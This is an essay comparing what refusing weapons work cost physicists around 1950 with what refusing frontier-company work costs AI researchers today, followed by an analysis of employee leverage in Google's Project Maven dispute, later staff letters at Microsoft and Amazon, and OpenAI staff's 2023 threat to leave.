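According to *Disrupting Science*, Kelly Moore's history of scientists' activism, a small group of pacifists formed the Society for Social Responsibility in Science around 1950. They wanted to persuade colleagues to renounce all research that might contribute to war, not just work on the hydrogen bomb. Even Wilson did not meet that standard, because the Navy had supported his laboratory.

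Such a broad refusal limited where a scientist could work. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* argues that nobody needed to bribe scientists to work on weapons, because their laboratories had come to depend on defence funds. Military agencies paid for most scientific jobs, directly or indirectly. If many scientists had refused, they would have had to leave science, because there was not enough civilian research to employ them. The society therefore helped its members look for non-military work. This helped individuals, but the society could not create many jobs, and it never grew large enough to leave the weapons laboratories short of staff.

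In West Germany, 18 leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, declared in April 1957 that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons in any way. They were known as the Göttingen Eighteen. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted nuclear weapons for the army and had described the smaller ones as little more than improved artillery. The declaration annoyed him, but he invited several of the scientists to talk, and none lost his post.

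The Germans gave up little, because their country had promised in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons and had no bomb project for them to turn down. They also supported civilian nuclear power, which offered plenty of interesting work. But they had made the kind of public commitment that the twelve Americans avoided, and any later German bomb project would have had to start without the country's best-known physicists.

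### The price of political suspicion

Other physicists' careers also suffered in these years, but often because of their politics rather than a refusal to work on weapons. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, had worked on the atomic bomb and helped prepare the first test. In 1949 he admitted to a congressional committee that he had once belonged to the Communist Party. He lost his job at the University of Minnesota, could not find another in physics, and spent about ten years as a cattle rancher in Colorado. He later taught at a high school before returning to university work.

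As chairman of the AEC's scientific advisers, J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but he did not refuse to help after Truman decided otherwise. He kept his position, gave Wheeler what Wheeler called "fatherly advice" about setting up Matterhorn, and supported the new design in 1951. The AEC still withdrew his clearance in 1954 because of his past links with Communists and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. He lost influence and reputation but kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

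Wilson suffered less than either of the Oppenheimer brothers, although he had refused more weapons work. He had already given up his security clearance, so nobody could hurt him by revoking it. This suggests that the government punished suspected disloyalty much more than it punished refusal.

The two were not completely separate. Lewis Strauss of the AEC said that the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, would make other physicists careful about what they said in public. Strauss later accused Oppenheimer of "sabotaging" the hydrogen bomb. Conant, who also opposed the bomb, lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950. A chemist who favoured the weapon told the FBI that he had helped to defeat Conant because Conant was too close to Oppenheimer. A physicist with left-wing friends therefore had more reason than Wilson to keep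 his objections to himself.

Loyalty checks could also make weapons work less attractive. A committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded in 1949 that the checks were driving able people out of military research. Some of the physicists who turned Teller down probably wanted to avoid being investigated as much as they wanted to avoid working on bombs.

### Pyotr Kapitza in the Soviet Union

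Pyotr Kapitza, one of the Soviet Union's leading physicists, sat on the first committee that advised the government on the atomic bomb. In November 1945 he refused to work under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police and was in charge of the project. The next year the government dismissed Kapitza as director of the Institute for Physical Problems, which he had founded, and as head of the state oxygen industry, according to the Kapitza Institute's *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*. He lived at his country house, where he did original research, until after Stalin's death and Beria's arrest in 1953.

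It is unclear how far Kapitza refused on moral grounds. Kozhevnikov (1991) notes that Western colleagues at first held him responsible for building the Soviet bomb, while others later reported that he had fallen into disgrace for refusing to build it. In his letters to Stalin he complained mainly about Beria's methods and about copying the American design, so he might well have continued under a different boss.

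Unlike Wilson, Kapitza could not move to another university with its own money, because the state controlled every laboratory. His reputation probably protected him from worse. Lev Landau, another famous Soviet physicist, did calculations for the bomb to keep himself safe and stopped after Stalin died. A young physicist without their fame would have risked much more by refusing, and his absence would have made little difference to the project. Kapitza's son told PBS that the authorities had already brought useful scientists back from the front, so they had young people ready for the work.

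### Junior physicists

Most of these physicists were already famous, which made it easier to refuse. Cornell wanted Wilson and Bethe whether or not they built bombs. Historians know about their decisions because archives kept their letters, while a graduate student who ignored a recruiter probably left no record.

The departures from Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 give some evidence of how less famous physicists fared. Many left within a year, and universities were keen to hire them. When Los Alamos tried to bring physicists back in 1950, universities were reluctant to release the best ones, and Bradbury wanted Truman to intervene. Teller also wrote to Robert Karplus and Joaquin Luttinger, two young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study who later became university professors. Their views on the bomb are unclear, but staying out of the project evidently did no lasting harm to a talented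 young theorist.

Students had less freedom. Wheeler told the head of Princeton's physics department that if graduate students had to do part of their training on military projects, they could hardly do better than the hydrogen bomb. From 1949 the government required an FBI investigation of anyone who received an Atomic Energy Commission fellowship, even for research that involved no secrets. Students could avoid this by finding other funding, but that was harder without a reputation.

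New graduates were also the easiest people for Los Alamos to hire. Most of its recruits in 1950 had just finished their doctorates, and some were exceptional. Richard Garwin, whom Fermi considered his best student ever, was 23 when he designed the first hydrogen device. Young physicists who refused could count on a decent career, but others their age were willing to take their places.

Ford was 24 when he joined in 1950. He wanted to follow Wheeler, and he believed the world would be safer if the United States got the bomb before the Soviet Union. He never regretted joining, but in the mid-1960s the Vietnam War changed his view of his country, and he gave up weapons research and all other secret work. By then he was an established physicist who could make a living by teaching.

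## What refusal cost physicists and what it costs AI researchers

For 20 years or so after the war, most established American physicists, like Kenneth Ford, could give up weapons work and live by teaching. Universities were hiring, paid only a little less than the weapons laboratories, and often had better machines for the most exciting research. An AI researcher who leaves a frontier company gives up far more money and far better equipment, although she will probably live more comfortably than the physicists did.

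### Pay at universities and weapons laboratories

In 1951 the median physicist with a doctorate earned $6,400 a year at a university and $8,000 in government or private industry. Sharp and Wood's *Earnings of Physicists, 1951* drew these figures from a federal survey in which 4,875 working physicists reported their professional income, including consulting fees and pay for summer teaching. Government jobs paid 25% more than university jobs, though part of the difference reflects age. Among physicists with doctorates in the same five-year age group, the government advantage averaged about 17%, ranging from 5% in the early forties to 27% in the late forties. Physicists under 25, few of whom had doctorates, earned the same at universities as in government.

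These are not the salaries of bomb designers, although the survey may have counted some Los Alamos staff as university employees, because the University of California ran the laboratory and paid them, according to *Notes on Los Alamos* (Meade 2017), an edited version of an anonymous 1954 report. Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, did not open until 1952. The best guide to Los Alamos pay is a 1963 talk by its director, Norris Bradbury, in *The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory* (Bradbury and Meade 2016). He explained that the laboratory based its salaries on a national survey, so that its scientists earned on average what their colleagues elsewhere did. If it already did this in 1951, a physicist with a doctorate would have earned about $7,100 there, which was the national median and 11% more than at a university.

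The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also subsidised the town of Los Alamos. In the 1951 financial year, it spent about $1.2 million more on running the town than it collected in rents and charges, or about $95 per resident. A family of four that received the full benefit would have gained $380. Adding this to the salary brings Los Alamos's advantage over a university to 17%, the same as in the comparison by age. Both methods are rough, but they suggest that refusing weapons work cost a typical physicist about 0.16 in the refusal rule, only slightly more than the Swiss premium of 0.14 for work in disapproved industries.

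Nobody at Los Alamos had shares to lose, because a university ran the laboratory without making a profit. Someone who resigned lost his future salary, and perhaps some pension rights, but no large payment that depended on staying until a certain date. Until the 1960s he also lost his home, because the government owned every house in the town and employees who left had to move out.

Bradbury said that job candidates usually asked about the research, housing, schools and medical care before salary. Scientists left mainly because they were dissatisfied with housing. Los Alamos does not seem to have relied on high pay to overcome moral objections.

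### A shortage of physicists

Before the war, the number of American physics doctorates awarded each year was on course to double in 18 years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, according to *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012), a study by a historian of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The number of institutions awarding these doctorates grew from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

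Despite this growth, employers wanted more physicists than were available. Throughout the 1950s, more employers than job seekers registered with the placement service of the American Institute of Physics. Universities needed teachers for the veterans who entered college with government support, and later for the extra students who enrolled after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

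College enrolments fell by about 15% between 1949 and 1951 as the veterans graduated, and Seltzer and Cain (1953), in *Employment Outlook for Physicists*, expected academic employment to stay level for a few years. They attributed the shortage of physicists mainly to the defence programme. The programme helped even physicists who refused defence work, because universities had to replace colleagues who accepted it. Those who refused could also work in industry, where much of the research served the military but companies funded more than half of all research themselves in 1952.

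Some of Bradbury's staff preferred a university post. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Bradbury complained about people who stayed at Los Alamos after the 1946 bomb tests and did no work while they looked for better jobs. He did not want to run "a rest home" for people hoping to become full professors.

These opportunities were mainly for white men. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) described an advertisement for a physics instructor at the US Naval Academy that told people not to apply unless they were "white male and an American citizen". The head of Berkeley's physics department, which then had the country's largest graduate programme in the subject, wrote that the department had never had a Black graduate student. Women physicists earned much less than men with the same education. A physicist whom most universities would not hire had much worse alternatives than Robert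 Wilson or Hans Bethe, and more to lose by refusing a job.

Physics jobs then quickly became scarce. By 1968 the placement service had nearly four job seekers for every advertised position, and in 1971 it had 1,053 people competing for 53 jobs. A physicist who gave up weapons work that year might have had to leave physics. AI researchers who refuse to work for the companies could face a similar problem if the companies cut staff, because many of those laid off would apply for the same university posts.

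### Accelerators and compute

Many physicists needed particle accelerators to do the experiments they cared about, just as AI researchers need computing power, and both are expensive. The government paid for accelerators at universities. *Physics Between War and Peace*, an essay on the war's effects, describes the reorganisation of science funding that gave rise to the Office of Naval Research, the AEC and the National Science Foundation.

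The historian Paul Forman found that American spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. Kaiser, who reports the figure, adds that most of the money for large accelerators came from the AEC. MIT had its own accelerator by the mid-1950s, and Berkeley's Bevatron, which filled a factory-sized building, accelerated particles to billions of electron volts.

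The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had less powerful accelerators. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory* (1951) lists a cyclotron, a betatron and several smaller machines, none of which exceeded 20 million electron volts. A physicist who wanted to discover new particles had a scientific reason to leave, even if he did not mind building bombs.

But Los Alamos had equipment that no campus could offer. It had two unusual nuclear reactors and was building a fast electronic computer. Its staff could also use test explosions to study matter at temperatures and pressures that nobody could produce elsewhere. People who left could not ask about secret projects. A scientist who had helped design one of the reactors left in 1947, and to find out how it was going he had to telegraph his old colleagues a riddle based on "Clementine", the song they named the reactor after.

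A safety researcher who leaves a frontier company loses access to secret systems, as the physicists did, but she also loses general-purpose equipment, which they kept.

Part of the reason is commercial. Accelerators produced nothing a company could sell, so governments bought most of them, and several universities could share one. The chips that train AI models can also serve paying customers, so a company gives up revenue when it lends them to academics. A government that wanted to give AI researchers the kind of access physicists had to accelerators would have to buy a great deal of compute at the prices companies pay.

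### The two costs side by side

The table compares what a person gives up or risks by refusing. Figures marked "measured" come from a count or survey, and those marked "estimated" depend on assumptions. The AI figures come from the earlier discussions of pay, shares, compute and university jobs. Hanna is the invented researcher who earns $450,000 a year plus shares.

| Item | Physicists around 1950 | AI researchers in 2026 |
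|---|---|---|
| Pay ratio | Measured: 1.25 to 1 for government over university. Estimated: 1.17 to 1 for Los Alamos | Estimated: about 8 to 1 in annual pay for Hanna, or 1.9 to 1 over her lifetime |
| Deferred wealth | Measured: no shares. Unknown: value of pension rights | Estimated: often millions of dollars in unvested shares |
| Research tools | Measured: more powerful accelerators at leading universities | Estimated: about 100 times as much compute per person at OpenAI as in a typical academic project |
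| Alternative posts | Measured: more employers than job seekers at the main placement service | Unknown: nobody has counted suitable posts outside the companies |
| Freedom to publish | Measured: more than 500 declassified papers about Los Alamos by 1951. Unknown: how many stayed secret | Measured: companies withheld training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 |
| Legal or political risk | Measured: more than a dozen investigations of theoretical physicists, 1948–54. Unknown: how much refusing added to the risk | Unknown: how often companies threaten or sue people who leave |
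| Employer | Measured: defence agencies also paid for 96% of academic physics research in 1949 | Measured: companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 |

Refusing gave physicists more freedom to publish, and it does the same for AI researchers. The Atomic Energy Commission encouraged its scientists to publish whatever it could declassify, but university physicists did not need its permission. AI researchers who move to a university can usually publish freely too, but they may lose access to the results that people most want to read.

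The next table puts the pay ratios into the refusal rule, leaving research opportunities aside.

| Comparison | Ratio | Logarithm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists, government over university, 1951 | 1.25 | 0.22 | Measured |
| The same, by age group | 1.17 | 0.16 | Measured |
| Academic AI researchers' gain from moving to industry, up to 2021 | 1.63 | 0.49 | Measured |
| Hanna, if she stays until her shares vest | 1.9 | 0.65 | Estimated |
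| Hanna, if she stays ten more years | 3.4 | 1.23 | Estimated |
| Pay needed to reach the top 1%, AI industry over academia, 2021 | 4.9 | 1.60 | Measured |

A typical physicist had to object to weapons work enough to give up about 15% of his lifetime resources, whereas Hanna has to object to her job enough to give up 48%, or 71% if she would otherwise stay for ten years. The difference is smaller for AI researchers who would earn ordinary industry salaries. They would gain 63%, the same as the 1951 gap between physicists aged 50 to 54 in private industry, who earned $12,200, and those at universities, who earned $7,500. But few of these older physicists would have had to build bombs to earn the higher salary.

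Research opportunities widen the gap further. Their value in the refusal rule, R, was probably close to zero for a physicist deciding whether to join Los Alamos, and negative if he wanted to work with a large accelerator. For a safety researcher who would give up 30% of her lifetime resources to keep studying frontier models, R is 0.36.

Colleagues' opinions may have mattered so much in 1950 because so little money was at stake that one respected person's approval or disapproval could settle the matter. The same person's disapproval would change Hanna's decision only if she were already close to leaving. The physicists who refused showed that their objections were worth more than about 0.16 to them, but nobody offered them enough to test whether those objections were worth 0.65.

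### Refusing weapons but not military money

Refusal may have required little sacrifice from physicists partly because most of them refused so little. Forman argued that military funders steered academic physicists toward techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, while the physicists thought they were following their curiosity. By his count, defence agencies, including the AEC, provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, similarly wrote that much of American physicists' working time since the early 1940s had been related to national security.

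A physicist who refused to design bombs rarely had to give up military money. Defence agencies had reason to support even Robert Wilson, because he published research the government could use and trained students Los Alamos could hire.

Refusing all defence money would have been much harder. If the total budget grew 25-fold and only 2% of it came from elsewhere, civilian funding in the mid-1950s was about half the entire prewar budget. This calculation is crude, since Forman's growth figure and his percentages may not cover exactly the same spending. American universities were also awarding more than three times as many physics doctorates a year as in 1940. A physicist who wanted a large accelerator and no military connection would probably have had to change fields or work without one. His R might have been as large as a safety researcher's is today.

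Forman's argument is a strong objection to the claim that every kind of refusal requires giving up more now. It does not affect the comparison between refusing a weapons job in 1950 and refusing a frontier company job in 2026, because most people who turn down either job still accept some support from the same source. An AI researcher at a university may use a company's open-weight models or apply for a grant that the companies fund. But the companies have less reason than the government did to equip someone who refuses to join them. The American government could benefit from almost any physicist in the country, but OpenAI gains little from an outsider's published discovery when Google can use it too.

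### Political danger

Physicists in the 1950s also risked anti-communist investigation, a danger that AI researchers mostly do not face. Investigators targeted theoretical physicists more often than any other scientists, with more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, according to *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War* (Kaiser, 2007). All of those targeted had some connection to J. Robert Oppenheimer. The United States had about 15,000 working physicists, so roughly one in a thousand was targeted, but the risk was much higher for left-wing theorists who had known him. The count also leaves out people who quietly lost a fellowship or a job offer.

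Political danger would have to add 0.49 to the physicist's cost to close the gap with Hanna's pay. Losing half of one's lifetime resources counts as 0.69, so refusing would have had to raise the chance of such a loss by about 70 percentage points. Nothing suggests that the increase came close to this for most physicists. However, the logarithm of income is a poor measure of the harm of an FBI investigation, which some people would give up a great deal of money to avoid.

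AI researchers face risks mostly from their employers, through confidentiality agreements and, at OpenAI until 2024, the possible loss of vested shares. The threat of losing $5 million in shares may frighten a researcher as much as a congressional hearing frightened a physicist, but unlike Frank Oppenheimer in the 1950s, she can still get another job in her field.

### Hardship and income forgone

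A person can give up a great deal of income without hardship. The $6,400 that the university physicist earned in 1951 would be worth about $80,000 today, half the $160,000 a university would pay Hanna. By that measure, she would live much better after refusing than he did. But she would give up about $1.1 million a year, nearly 80 times the roughly $14,000 in today's money that he gave up.

Whether Hanna loses more by refusing than the physicist did depends on how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. If satisfaction is the logarithm of total pay, only ratios matter, and Hanna loses 0.65, about four times the physicist's 0.16. The gap is smaller if satisfaction is −1/c, where c is total pay in millions of dollars. Over the 28 years in Hanna's calculation, the physicist would have received $2.26 million in today's money at a university or $2.64 million at Los Alamos, so he lost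 0.06 by refusing. Hanna's totals of $4.5 million and $8.7 million give a loss of 0.11, which is less than double the physicist's.

People probably see such a loss differently. Daniel Kokotajlo said his family was doing fine, even though he expected to lose most of its wealth. If a colleague had bought an expensive house because she expected her shares to vest, the same loss could force her to sell it.

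## Project Maven and how scarce staff gain leverage

A researcher who resigns alone in protest gives up the job's pay, shares and computing power. If a group threatens to resign, the company may give way before anyone has to leave. In the best-known case in AI, Google let its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon lapse after thousands of employees objected in 2018.

### When a threat to leave works

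The scarcity that raises researchers' pay also makes it slow or expensive to find and train replacements. This gives employees leverage, the ability to change a company's decision. One person seldom has enough leverage to outweigh the value of a contract, but a group may.

Suppose n people threaten to leave over a piece of work worth V to the company. Management thinks each of them would really go with probability p, and each departure would cost L. Giving in is then the cheaper choice when

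p × n × L > V

A threat to quit works only if management believes it, enough key people make it together, and the disputed work is worth less than the staff the company would lose. Rivals matter mainly because they can make the threat more believable. If a competitor would hire the protesters at similar pay, they would lose little by leaving.

In an invented example, a company expects a $60 million profit from a contract. Forty specialists, who would each cost $5 million to replace, threaten to resign unless it drops the work. If management thinks half of them mean it, the expected loss is $100 million and the company should give in. If only ten people make the threat and management still thinks half mean it, the expected loss is $25 million and the company should keep the contract. It should also keep the contract if all forty make the threat but rivals have stopped hiring and management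 thinks only one in five would leave, an expected loss of $40 million.

Real losses probably grow faster than the number of people who leave, since a team can cover for one missing colleague but not for 20. But the company can try to divide the group. If bonuses of $1 million each persuaded 30 of the 40 to stay, it would pay $30 million and expect to lose $25 million from the other ten. The total of $55 million is slightly less than the contract is worth.

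A joint threat also lowers the expected loss for each person who makes it, compared with resigning alone. Hanna, the invented researcher, would lose 0.65 in the refusal rule if she resigned alone. If a joint threat had a 60% chance of success, her expected loss would fall to 0.26, because she would lose her job only if the threat failed. But she would do better still if her colleagues made the threat and she kept quiet, which is one reason such threats are hard to organise.

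### The drone contract

The Pentagon approved Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to video from military drones, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The armed forces had 1,100 drones and wanted software to help analysts interpret the images and choose targets in the war against the Islamic State. Google won a share of the work that September through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and did not announce it (The Intercept, 2018).

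The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Google's share of Project Maven was worth $15 million over 18 months. In the emails, a sales executive expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept took this as Google's future revenue, although the wording could also describe the whole programme's budget. The executive linked Maven to a much larger military cloud contract, apparently JEDI, worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which the executive called "priceless".

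Fei-Fei Li, then at Google Cloud, warned in the same exchange that military AI was "red meat to the media". Google's executives were therefore worried about bad publicity months before the public heard of the contract.

### The protest in order

Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to select people to kill, according to an account republished by the AI Now Institute. In March 2018 Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract, and on 13 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to Google's leaders to ask about the company's part in the project.

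Google let its employees argue about the contract openly. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, debated it with Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher and leading opponent, and Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer. They held the debate three times in one day so that staff around the world could watch. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018) reports that Greene said Maven did not use AI for offensive purposes, and Whittaker replied that it was hard to draw a line on how the military would use it. Greene also told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

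By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that dozens of them were senior engineers. The signatories warned that the work would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent" (The Washington Times, 2018). A spokesman replied that most had signed before the company could explain the project (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*). But the number of signatures passed 4,000 by June, so hundreds signed after hearing the explanation.

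About a dozen employees resigned, according to most reports from the time, though *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) puts the number in the dozens. Gizmodo (2018) called the departures the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than 700 academics also signed a letter asking Google to end the contract.

Greene told her staff on 1 June that Google would finish the contract in March 2019, with "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to use AI for weapons, or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (SpaceWar's *Google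 won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018)). Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025.

### Why Google gave way

Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). "Backlash" could mean the petition, the press coverage or both, and the two are hard to separate. The first news reports prompted much of the discussion that led to the petition. The petition, the resignations and emails probably leaked by employees then gave journalists more to write about.

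Even so, staff pressure was probably necessary for Google to leave. Amazon also handled some Maven work, according to Google's emails, and no comparable revolt drove it out. Press attention was evidently not enough to make every company leave. Google was more exposed because a large group of its employees objected and it had a reputation for avoiding military work.

The contract's small revenue also made it easier for Google to give in. If each departure cost Google $1 million, losing 15 people would have cost as much as its entire $15 million share, and about a dozen had already left. If executives were instead thinking of $250 million a year, they would have had to fear about 250 departures, or 6% of the people who signed, for the losses to match a single year of revenue. Nothing in the published reports shows that they expected so many to leave, and signing is much weaker evidence that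 someone intends to resign than actually resigning.

Google conceded less than the protesters had asked for. They wanted it to cancel the contract at once and stay out of military work altogether. Google instead completed the contract and was still bidding for JEDI when Greene spoke, though it withdrew from that competition in October 2018. Maven is therefore good evidence that staff can push a company out of a marginal project when the press is covering the dispute, but weak evidence that their threat to leave would have been enough without the publicity.

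### Who took over the work

The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. In March 2019 Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers (The Intercept (2019)). Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. According to Kraus, the Maven team went on using Google's algorithms under this arrangement until early 2020, when Apple bought the new supplier and ended the supplier's military work.

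Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in. The Next Web (2019) reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, was working on Maven by December 2019. Palantir's version became the project's main software, and a member of the Maven team told Manson that the work "brought Palantir back to life". All the American armed services now use the software, and NATO bought its own version in 2025.

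The refusal may still have delayed the project. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for holding it up, and said that ten Afghan civilians killed by a drone strike in 2021 would otherwise have lived. Nobody can check that claim, and he had an interest in defending the project. But it shows that people who slow a technology can also face moral criticism, if others believe the technology would have saved lives.

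### Belfield's account of bargaining power

Belfield's study, written soon after these events, is still the fullest account of why the staff had power. He took a list of five factors from the labour relations scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis and judged that four favoured employees.

| Factor | Belfield's judgement in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Product | Favourable: online services need constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity |
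| Structure of bargaining | Unfavourable: few staff belong to unions, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can say |
| Type of work | Favourable: companies depend on skilled people and cannot run with a skeleton crew |
| Labour market | Favourable: high salaries show that demand exceeds supply |
| Willingness to act together | Fairly favourable: several well-known people had already resigned on principle |

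For the last factor, he cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The 16% figure is surprisingly high, possibly because people who have resigned on principle are keener to answer such a survey.

Belfield's second explanation is that AI researchers have influence because they are a network of trusted experts with shared beliefs. On this view, Google's managers may have changed their minds partly because people they respected told them the work was wrong. This influence is closer to stigma than to bargaining, since it depends on managers caring what the experts think. It also depends on the experts agreeing, and Belfield worried that a larger field, whose members had not all attended the same small conferences, would be less united.

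In an appendix he treated employees as a "veto player", meaning a group whose consent is necessary for change. He suggested that the government and company managers had not expected the staff to be a third party to their negotiations. Maven's later history shows the limit of that veto, since Google's employees could keep Google out but had no say over Palantir, Microsoft or Amazon.

### Refusing the main product

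Google could drop Maven and carry on with almost everything else it did, but staff who ask a frontier company to stop building superintelligence are asking it to give up its main goal. If its most advanced models are worth $500 billion to it, agreeing to stop would lose it that amount for certain, whereas it would lose at most that amount if every researcher resigned, and it might manage to rebuild the team. So if managers care only about the company's value, no threat of resignation can make stopping the cheaper choice, however scarce the staff are.

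Staff could still win a smaller concession, such as a safety test that delayed a model and cost $2 billion. At the rates in the earlier example, 800 people would be enough, and perhaps far fewer if they all worked on training the model. Departures can also slow a company that refuses to give in, though the people who leave then take the full loss themselves.

Researchers who object to superintelligence also gain less leverage from rival employers. An engineer who objected to Maven could look for a job at a company that did no military work, but no rival frontier company would suit these researchers, so their threat to leave is less believable.

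A company also has more to lose by giving in when it has competitors, because a rival may take its customers as well as the work. To prevent that, staff at several companies would have to act together, including staff at companies where few employees object. If a threat succeeds at only one company, the work may move to the employer whose staff object least, as happened with Maven.

### AI that makes staff less scarce

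Belfield expected any growth in the labour supply to come from new graduates and online courses. AI systems that do research could reduce L much faster. If they cut the cost of losing each specialist in the earlier example from $5 million to $2 million, the same 40 people would threaten a loss of only $40 million, and the company would keep its $60 million contract.

Some employees think this is already happening. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who said automation was reducing headcounts and had made it harder to mount the kind of pushback that ended Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven also blamed layoffs, and said Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest. These are opinions from the losing side of a dispute, and closing the mailing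 lists would have weakened employees even without automation.

Wider labour data suggest that junior staff have more to fear than senior staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied American payroll records up to September 2025. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The result remained when the researchers excluded technology firms.

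The use of research assistants in economics has fallen less. Wallsten's *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (2026) used language models to read the acknowledgements in 11,718 working papers. The share of papers that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after it. In a small series on statistical methods, only 2 of 28 papers thanked one in 2026, and 8 disclosed AI use. Papers appear long after the research is done, so these figures probably understate what the newest systems can replace.

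AI may also make some researchers harder to do without. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours a week, a team of 40 could lose about seven members and keep up its old output. But the scientists mostly spent the time on more research, and they reported a growing backlog of untested ideas and a need for people to check results.

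No published study seems to have measured whether researchers at frontier companies have become easier to replace. As Frazier and Chandar observed, these companies were still recruiting from universities in September 2026, even though AI agents already did much of OpenAI's research work. The companies may come to need fewer people while depending more on each of them. Twelve researchers who would each cost $10 million to lose have as much leverage as 24 who would each cost $5 million, and could agree on a threat more easily. The company would also find it easier to pay all twelve to stay.

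## Employee refusals after Project Maven

After Google let its Maven contract lapse, employees at Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Google made many more demands of their employers. The results mostly fit the rule that a company gives in when it would lose more from the likely departures than the disputed work is worth, but the clearest victory went to OpenAI employees who demanded their chief executive's return.

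### Letters at Microsoft and Amazon

In June 2018 more than 100 Microsoft employees asked their chief executive, Satya Nadella, to cancel a $19.4 million cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains and deports migrants. Several hundred more employees soon signed the request. The American government was then separating migrant families at the border. Nadella condemned the separations but kept the contract, which he said covered services such as email, calendars and document management.

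That contract was worth about as much as Google's share of Maven, so companies clearly don't always give in just because little money is at stake. The petition at Microsoft was much smaller than the one at Google, and no comparable wave of resignations followed.

Two other letters from Microsoft employees concerned much larger sums. In October 2018 an anonymous group of employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, the $10 billion military cloud contract that Google had just stopped pursuing. Microsoft bid anyway and won a year later, but the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In February 2019 at least 50 employees asked Microsoft to end a $479 million deal to supply the US Army with headsets, because they did not want to help soldiers kill. Nadella refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. If each departure had cost Microsoft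 $1 million, 479 departures would have cost as much as the headset deal was worth, and 10,000 would have cost as much as JEDI was worth.

At Amazon, employees wrote to Jeff Bezos in June 2018 to ask the company to stop selling its face recognition software to the police. In October, one of them wrote that 450 people had signed. Amazon went on selling the software for two years, then paused police use in June 2020. The pause came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the letter probably had little to do with the decision.

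A campaign about climate change achieved more. In 2019 more than 8,700 Amazon employees signed a public letter asking for a plan to cut the company's emissions, and many of them planned to walk out on 20 September. The day before, Bezos promised that Amazon would reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040, but he rejected the employees' request that it stop helping its oil and gas customers extract more fuel. In April 2020 Amazon dismissed two of the campaign's leaders, saying they had broken company rules. Federal labour officials later found that the dismissals were illegal retaliation, and Amazon settled the case.

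### OpenAI's staff and the return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost the entire staff then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI* (Catacora, 2023) gives the number of signatories as over 730, while Fortune (2025) gives 770, roughly the size of the whole company. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

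The signatories threatened to join a new AI research team at Microsoft, which had said it would take them all and match their pay. They risked very little, since the ratio between the two jobs in the refusal rule was close to 1. This made the threat easy to believe, and if they had carried it out, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any employees.

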